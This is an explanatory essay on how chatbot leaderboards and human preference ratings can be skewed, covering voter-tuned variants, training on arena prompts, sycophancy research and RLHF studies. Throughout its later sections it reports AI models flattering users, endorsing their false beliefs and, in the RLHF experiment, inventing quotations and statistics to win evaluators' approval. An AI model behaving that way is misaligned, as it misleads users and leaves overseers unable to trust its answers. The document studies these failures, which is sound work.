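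The episode shows how much a model's rank can depend on tuning for voters. Meta used the experimental version's votes to support a claim about value for money, but people who downloaded Maverick because of that score got the released version, which voters liked much less. In September 2025, Scale AI's arena ranked the released version 12th of 13 by score, although all the other models were newer.

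### Picking the best of many variants

A developer that doesn't deliberately tune a model for voters can still gain votes by entering several private variants and publishing the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

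Publishing the best variant raises the score in two ways. One is luck. Every score contains some sampling error, and the top scorer has probably had a favorable one. For variants of equal quality,

expected gain ≈ c × s

Here s is the standard error of one variant's score, and c rises with the number of variants, from about 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten, 1.9 for twenty and 2.2 for fifty. If each variant has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, s is about 6 Elo points, and the best of fifty identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

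In its reply to the paper, Arena gave a similar figure for the gain, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the error shrinks as new votes come in. If a published model collects another 27,000 votes, the original 3,000 are a tenth of the total, and an 11-point error falls to about one point.

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of the results, but about 50 points from twenty in their main text. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the size of the gain. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires about 65. With thousands of votes per variant, sampling error can't produce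 differences that large, so some variants would have to be better at winning votes.

The other source of gain is choosing a variant that voters really do prefer, and more votes don't remove it. Arena sees nothing wrong with this, since helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. That is reasonable if voters choose the more useful variant, but if the variants differ mainly in how confident or cheerful they sound, the developer has found the one that best suits voters' taste.

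Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model in the real arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as Arena points out. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

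Arena also denies favoring large companies. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. After the dispute, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that best suits voters' taste.

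### Training on what voters ask

Developers can also train on data from the arena. Each battle sends a user's prompt to the models, and companies that run their own models can collect it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that these models tend to come from the largest laboratories.

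Old prompts help because people repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from five months of prompts cut the total by about 20%.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a tuned 8B Llama model.

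| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by the equivalent of about 205 Elo points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Arena replied that the result isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. Arena is right that the 205 points can't be applied to the live arena. But the experiment is good evidence that training on one group's prompts can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts without increasing its academic knowledge.

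Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar prompts but not on others. A more favorable explanation is that arena prompts are real requests, so training on them may make a model more useful to the people who send them. InstructGPT gained in the same way from training on prompts like those of OpenAI's customers. Which explanation is right for a given user depends partly on how closely that user resembles the voters.

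### Who votes, and on what

Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users, according to Singh and colleagues, so it gets many puzzles and maths problems. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents. Its users became more international, and the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model can therefore do better or worse because the voters have changed.

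Scale AI instead collects votes from people who are using its chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between the model they are using and another one. They can decline before seeing either answer. After the vote, the chat continues from the winning answer, so voters have some reason to choose one they can work with. They also vote on later turns, when they may already know what the model got wrong.

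These users aren't typical of the public either. Their median age is 31, 88.6% have a college degree, and about a third live in Asia. But most of their prompts are everyday conversation and general questions, while 12.4% are coding and 4.0% are reasoning. Claude's extra reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give the reasoning versions an overall advantage. That ranking would be a poor guide for someone whose problems are mostly difficult.

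Voters in the more natural setting still favored longer and better-formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

People can also manipulate votes, for example by using several identities, so Scale AI admits only verified users and allows each person one account. About 60% of its participants have voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of all votes, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the results.

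### Arena in late 2026

The leading models on Arena now have very close scores. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the weekly rankings. A 24-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Fable 5.2 had the same score as the older Claude Opus 4.6, so any improvements Anthropic made between the two models did not raise its score.

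In 2025, one standard deviation of extra length was worth 41 points, more than the whole 24-point gap. Arena's default text ranking already corrects for style, but an error in that correction even half as large as the length effect could move a model several places. Such an error would matter much less for a gap like the 237 points between Vicuna-13B and its base model in 2023.

Arena also makes money from companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. This gives outsiders more reason to check the rankings, though it doesn't show that they are biased.

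### The case for arenas

Arenas have some advantages over fixed tests. Developers can train on the questions in a published test, intentionally or not, and a model's score may then reflect memory. Most arena prompts are new, despite the repeats that Singh and colleagues found, and people write them because they want to see the answers.

Chatbot arenas also collect enough votes to measure small differences. 凤凰网 reported that in early September 2026, Claude Fable 5's score had a margin of error of 5 points after 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6's had a margin of 4 after 72,099. More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove the effect of a preference that most voters share.

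Published data let outsiders find such preferences. Singh and colleagues relied heavily on records that Arena had released, and the public could see how the experimental Maverick wrote because LMArena published its battles. But developers can train on the same data. Scale AI refuses to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings and withholds similar data for 60 days after collection. This makes its arena harder to train for, but outsiders can't audit it as thoroughly as Singh and colleagues audited Arena.

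## Do raters reward answers that agree with them?

Most raters like lists, so a developer can win votes by adding them to every answer. Agreement is harder to supply because it depends on what each rater already believes. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raises a model's win rate when raters mistake agreement for quality and prefer an answer that endorses their belief to one that questions it.

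A sycophantic answer can endorse a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure colds, praise poor work, such as a dull cover letter, or approve of the user's conduct, such as skipping their sister's wedding. A doctor could correct the claim and a recruiter could criticise the letter, but people may not agree on whether the user was right to skip the wedding. In each case, the rater votes before the answer's consequences can be seen, such as a cold that persists, a failed application or a sister who stops calling.

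### Agreement in preference data

The best-known evidence that human votes reward agreement is three years old and concerns obsolete models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons Anthropic published for training helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in data held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

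Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it wasn't always the top one. The raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Between otherwise even answers, six points means a 56% win rate, or a lead of 42 Elo points. In Arena's 2024 votes, one standard deviation of extra length gave about the same advantage.

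Not all of the effect is sycophancy. The feature covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs, and respecting a stated preference is doing what the user asked. Users' beliefs are also often right. However, the regression started from the assumption that every effect was small, which pulls the estimates toward zero.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For the sycophantic answer, they used the one that a reward model scored highest among 4,096 attempts to agree convincingly. They compared it with two kinds of correct answer, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why.

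The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, since a reader learns almost nothing from a bare correction. The reward model usually scored explained corrections above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, five for each pair, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

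These crowd workers did not necessarily hold the false beliefs, and they were not allowed to look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, they may have found it convincing rather than flattering. The experiment therefore shows that people with no stake in a false claim can prefer a well-written answer that endorses it. It does not measure how much more often the person who made the claim would prefer that answer.

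### From votes to models

Training on such votes had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to a user's stated opinion of a text and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, though it was already sycophantic before that stage. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model rewarded several qualities, only one of which was agreement.

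In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to finished assistant. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every fine-tuned version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

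This matters when comparing tuned and base models, because only the tuned model has learned to back down when a user objects. Backing down is useful if the objection is right, but if it is wrong, the user gets a worse answer and may well prefer it.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy in all five reward models they tested, including some of the best available. They reduced the models' preferences about length by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones and removing it. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which they think is too entangled with context to lie along one direction.

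Arena's corrections face a similar difficulty. A program can count words and headers without any information about the user, but detecting sycophancy requires information about what the user believes and whether it is true. Correcting for cheerful tone doesn't solve this, since an answer can confirm a false belief in a neutral tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own measures of approval favored it, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

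The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the effects worse in some cases.

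Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people use the model. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

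OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the model. By Sunday 27 April it had decided this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

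The episode is strong evidence that people can prefer a model in a test even though its developer judges it worse a few days later. It is weaker evidence about how many votes sycophancy gains a model, because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and the update changed other things that users may have liked. User feedback was still useful, since reactions after the release were among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse the update. A person who rates one pleasant reply may not notice a pattern that becomes obvious over a weekend of use.

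OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good.

### Being told you were right

Experiments can separate the effect of approval from the effects of other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 Americans received either approval or disapproval from an AI model about a conflict with another person.

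In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each case. Participants read one reply, which either approved of their conduct or agreed with Reddit. In the third experiment they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference that approval made, on seven-point scales:

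| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, but approval had a larger effect on how they saw the conflict. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

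Cheng and colleagues did not measure a win rate, because each participant rated only one model, but the live chats allow a rough estimate. The margin of error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the approving model would be higher than one of the disapproving model about 59% of the time, a lead of 64 Elo points. Someone who saw both replies side by side might react differently, perhaps because the contrast would make the flattery easier to spot.

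Participants were responding to the verdict, not to friendly wording. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to the quality ratings. Participants also seem not to have recognised the approval as flattery, because they described approving and disapproving models as objective equally often (Stanford, 2026). Asking raters to disregard flattery may therefore not help much.

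An important weakness of the experiments is that they compare approval only with disapproval. In the live study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some participants had probably done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate that chatbot poorly. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence on this point because outsiders had judged the poster to be at fault. A neutral reply might have shown how much of the gap was a reward for approval and how much was a penalty for criticism, but the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approving.

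The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Warmth and accuracy

Developers who expect users to like a friendlier model may train it to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five existing assistants on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with checkable answers about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

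The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user added a false belief, such as saying they thought the capital of France was London, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The largest gap from any single addition was 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness without a false belief.

Fine-tuning in general did not cause the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length. The smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU, but scores on MMLU and GSM8K otherwise hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks could easily miss the problem.

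Nobody in this study voted on the answers, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the warm models. Cheng and colleagues found no clear gain in quality ratings from warm wording, and a very positive tone added only about 5 Elo points in LMArena's regression. Training a model to be warm in order to win votes might therefore make it much less accurate for only a small gain in votes. Ibrahim and colleagues note that messages combining a factual question with personal feelings may be rare in practice. If so, the average loss of accuracy would be smaller for real users than in their tests.

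### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Participants in an experiment have little to lose from bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. An automated system flagged conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about the world, leave moral judgments to the model, or act against their own values. In some flagged conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

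The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

The researchers found that, among conversations users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average for all three kinds of harm. On this evidence, conversations with a thumbs-up are slightly more likely than the average rated conversation to have been flagged.

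The comparison is limited because it is between different conversations rather than different replies to the same message, and people who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may rate it generously whatever it says. The system also flagged only the potential for harm, and most transcripts don't show what happened next. In a few, users came back to say that they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". If they had given a thumbs-up when Claude drafted the message, it would have counted as a success despite their later regret.

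The researchers wrote artificial prompts and scored possible replies to each with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reward model sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. The researchers acknowledge that their results could also mean that many people may want to defer to someone else, and that the ratings accurately reflect this preference.

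### When encouragement helps

People sometimes need encouragement. A beginner may give up writing after hearing an honest list of the faults in their first short story, and a person who has left an abusive partner may need to hear that they did the right thing. A rater who prefers a supportive answer in these cases is judging usefulness correctly.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has neglected how people perceive models' answers, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behavior. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly address the first problem, but the second still affects measurements. For example, counting how often a model endorses a user's actions doesn't show how often the user deserved the endorsement.

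In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, varying only what the user wanted to hear. The feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when they claimed to dislike it. Kindness could explain gentler comments on a poem the user had written, but not harsher comments on one the user disliked. However, GPT-4 scored only whether the feedback was more positive, so a higher score could reflect a softer tone rather than a different assessment.

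An answer can both encourage and correct someone, for example by telling a beginning writer that the dialogue works but the ending doesn't. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they call it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. A vote between a flattering answer and a blunt one can't show whether the user would have preferred an answer that was both warm and honest.

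### Someone else's prompt or your own

Sycophancy probably did little to raise InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3. The contractors were told to favor truthfulness, and they usually had no belief or reputation of their own at stake in a stranger's request. Many of the requests were for stories and similar text, where a model has little to agree or disagree with. A model also can't back down under pressure, a habit that Yao and colleagues traced to fine-tuning, unless a user objects.

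Even detached raters may reward answers that agree with the user. A contractor might reasonably guess that a customer wanted to be told they were right. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers sometimes chose answers that endorsed a misconception that was not their own.

Cheng and colleagues found a smaller effect when people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat than when they imagined being in someone else's. We might expect a much larger effect in the chat, because there the rater is the person being flattered. But the studies differed in too many other ways to show whether being flattered personally changes the effect. The imagined conflicts came with a single written reply, while people discussed their own in a long conversation. Participants in the imagined dilemmas were also asked to put themselves in the poster's place, which contractors are not asked to do.

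The larger difference between the two settings may be how often a model has the chance to flatter. Suppose one prompt in ten states a belief that one model agrees with and an otherwise equal model does not. Suppose also that agreeing raises a model's chance of winning by six percentage points, the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. The agreeable model would then win 50.6% of comparisons overall, a lead of about 4 Elo points, which is tiny compared with the largest InstructGPT's 156-point lead over GPT-3 with worked examples.

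Suppose that half of the prompts ask for advice about the user's own affairs, and that approval adds nine percentage points to the win rate on those prompts, as in the rough conversion from the live chats. The agreeable model would then win 54.5% of the time overall and lead by 31 rating points, which is more than the gap between first and seventh place on Arena in November 2026. Arena's visitors send many puzzles and coding problems, so the true lead there is probably much smaller. It could be much closer to 31 points for an assistant that people use mainly for personal advice.

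## Can raters tell when a convincing answer is wrong?

Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject often has no quick way to check the answer, so they have to judge it by whether it sounds right. In Hosking and colleagues' tests, crowd workers missed most of the mistakes in answers written to sound confident. If fine-tuning teaches a model to sound right without making it more accurate, raters will overestimate tuned models, especially on hard questions.

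### Small models that copied ChatGPT

In 2023, developers found that they could build an assistant cheaply by fine-tuning an open base model on answers from ChatGPT. Vicuna-13B was built this way. It easily outscored its base model on Chatbot Arena, and its developers put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much this training really improved a model. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

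They then paid 71 crowd workers to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided the result. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure counts a tie as a full success, so it isn't a win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all of those answers were ties, to 70%, if none were. Even at 35%, ChatGPT would be only about 108 Elo points ahead.

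The copies, however, did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions answerable from Wikipedia). Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but the 13B model's scores on two tasks show what did. The summary scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

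| Model | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, no tuning | 20 | 27.3 |
| Tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| Tuned on ChatGPT answers to that one task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Training a small model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to short factual questions closed nearly two thirds of its gap with ChatGPT on Natural Questions, so a small model can learn a narrow skill by copying. But training on a general sample of conversations lowered its score on the same questions.

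The general conversations did teach the copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the base model's answer contained one 13% of the time and the copy's 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of both the copy's and ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Someone asks how "actor-critic" methods improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. The main difference is that they add a critic, a second network that estimates how well the program is doing. ChatGPT's answer explains this and is mostly correct. The copy's answer also has an opening paragraph, a numbered list of differences and a summary, but its first point is that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for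 each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers judged the whole answer to be wrong. A specialist would notice the error at once, but both answers would look like tidy explanations to other readers.

The researchers removed coding prompts from the comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably. Of 50 requests they sampled from the shared conversations, 16% were about code. Removing these prompts was sensible, but the 70% figure therefore excludes a common kind of request on which the copies were weak. The figure still includes any other specialist questions that crowd workers couldn't check.

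### Were the crowd workers wrong?

The gap between ratings and test scores doesn't prove that the raters missed errors. Gudibande and colleagues did not report checking the accuracy of the 255 pairs of answers that the crowd workers compared. Many requests in the shared conversations were for writing or ideas, and a 13B model might handle those nearly as well as ChatGPT. If so, the crowd workers could have judged the answers they saw correctly, while the tests measured abilities that those prompts seldom required.

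The drop in Natural Questions scores may also overstate how much knowledge the copies lost. The test gives credit only for an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model trained on chatty replies can lose points for wording. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the format of the tests. But wording doesn't explain why the copies failed to improve on MMLU, where they only had to pick an option.

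The copies also stayed on task, while the base models often failed to follow instructions, and they wrote less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. These are large gains in usefulness for someone who wants a polite reply to a customer, and the raters were right to reward them.

Raters could also detect a difference in ability when it was large enough. Copies built on larger base models got higher ratings and higher test scores. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same pattern, though it favored ChatGPT slightly more than people did. But the crowd's ratings were much less useful for telling how far a copy was from the model it imitated, because imitation had removed the differences in style that might have revealed the gap.

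Like OpenAI in its account of InstructGPT, Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. They also warn that training a small model on answers that rely on facts it never learned may teach it to guess. A model trained to imitate ChatGPT is given thousands of confident answers of this kind, and the confident tone is the easiest thing for it to learn from them.

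### Failures that look like answers

Obvious failures, like GPT-3's four multiple-choice options, are less common among tuned models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models from three families, including base and tuned versions of BLOOM and LLaMA. The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and carried out practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers sorted the responses into correct, wrong and "avoidant" answers, the last of which included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

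Tuned models were correct more often than base models, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. They tended to give plausible wrong answers where base models tended to produce text that no one could take for an answer. The models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, the way a cautious person would.

In a second experiment, people marked each of the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty at which the models seldom erred and people seldom accepted an error. They found one only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, both simple to verify. Elsewhere people often accepted wrong answers, and although they could tell which questions were hard, they did not reject more of the answers to them. Most participants were not experts, and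 the models, released between 2020 and 2023, did not use tools or reason at length before answering. A current model would get most of these questions right, but people would have as much difficulty spotting the remaining errors.

This difference in how the models fail can produce a win rate above 50% on its own. Suppose a tuned model and a base model each answer 60% of questions correctly, and whether one model gets a question right is independent of whether the other does. Raters notice all of the base model's wrong answers but only half of the tuned model's. When both answers look right or both look wrong, raters choose at random.

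| Tuned model | Base model | Share of questions | Tuned model's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 36% | 18% |
| right | fails | 24% | 24% |
| wrong | right | 24% | 6% |
| wrong | fails | 16% | 12% |

The tuned model wins 60% of the comparisons, a lead of about 70 Elo points, though it is no more accurate. It may well be less useful, because a user who would look elsewhere after an obvious failure may act on a plausible wrong answer.

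### Approval after RLHF

Copying produces convincing wrong answers because the copied style is convincing. RLHF could produce them more directly, since it rewards whatever raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks where they could check the answers.

In the reading task, a 7B Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a 7B DeepSeek model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Both models had already been through SFT. For reading, the researchers then ran RLHF twice, using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes in one run and on people's judgments of similar arguments in the other. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code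 in much the same way.

Evaluators then judged the models' output on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

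| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the extra approval went to answers that were no better than before. In one reading condition, evaluators did worse than random guessing. Laziness doesn't explain their errors, since the reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests of their own.

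The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported by invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs now tended to pass. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test. The program from after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

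Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward instead of predicted approval, and had people judge their answers to 160 questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The model trained on the reading task was not rewarded for good explanations, so it often gave poor arguments for correct answers, and evaluators said they weren't sure. Approval can therefore fail to reflect a real improvement, as well as suggest one that didn't happen.

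### A dispute about the RLHF experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained their models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program cut each passage to 482 tokens, when the average passage had about 5,000. In around 87% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. Training therefore couldn't teach the reading model to answer correctly, and could only make its arguments sound more persuasive.

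Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the reward model based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that developers with limited computing power often cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper mentions neither choice. They found milder problems in the programming experiment, where the training program cut off about a third of the puzzles, but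 said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the result.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it leaves the human results unchanged, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Evaluators who had a few minutes to judge a well-argued wrong answer accepted it about two thirds of the time. The corrected run also suggests that a model is likely to learn such arguments when it can't find the right answer, either because the passage is missing or because it lacks the knowledge. It can then win approval only by sounding right, though giving the right answer is a good way to win approval when the model can find it. Small models will lack the right answer more often than large ones.

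The evaluators had only three minutes, though a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The answer key for the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the task required time more than special knowledge. But Wen and colleagues point out that arena votes often come from people who spend about a minute. Arena voters do have a second answer to compare, and if the two contradict each other, the voter knows that at least one is wrong.

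### What agreement between raters can show

Preference studies rarely have an answer key, so they usually report how often raters agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. The figures below come from Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues for the Reddit summaries, and Chiang and colleagues for two sets of Arena battles, one between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b and the other between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

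| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT contractors who did not | 77.3% |
| Contractors and researchers, Reddit summaries | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, Reddit summaries | 73% |
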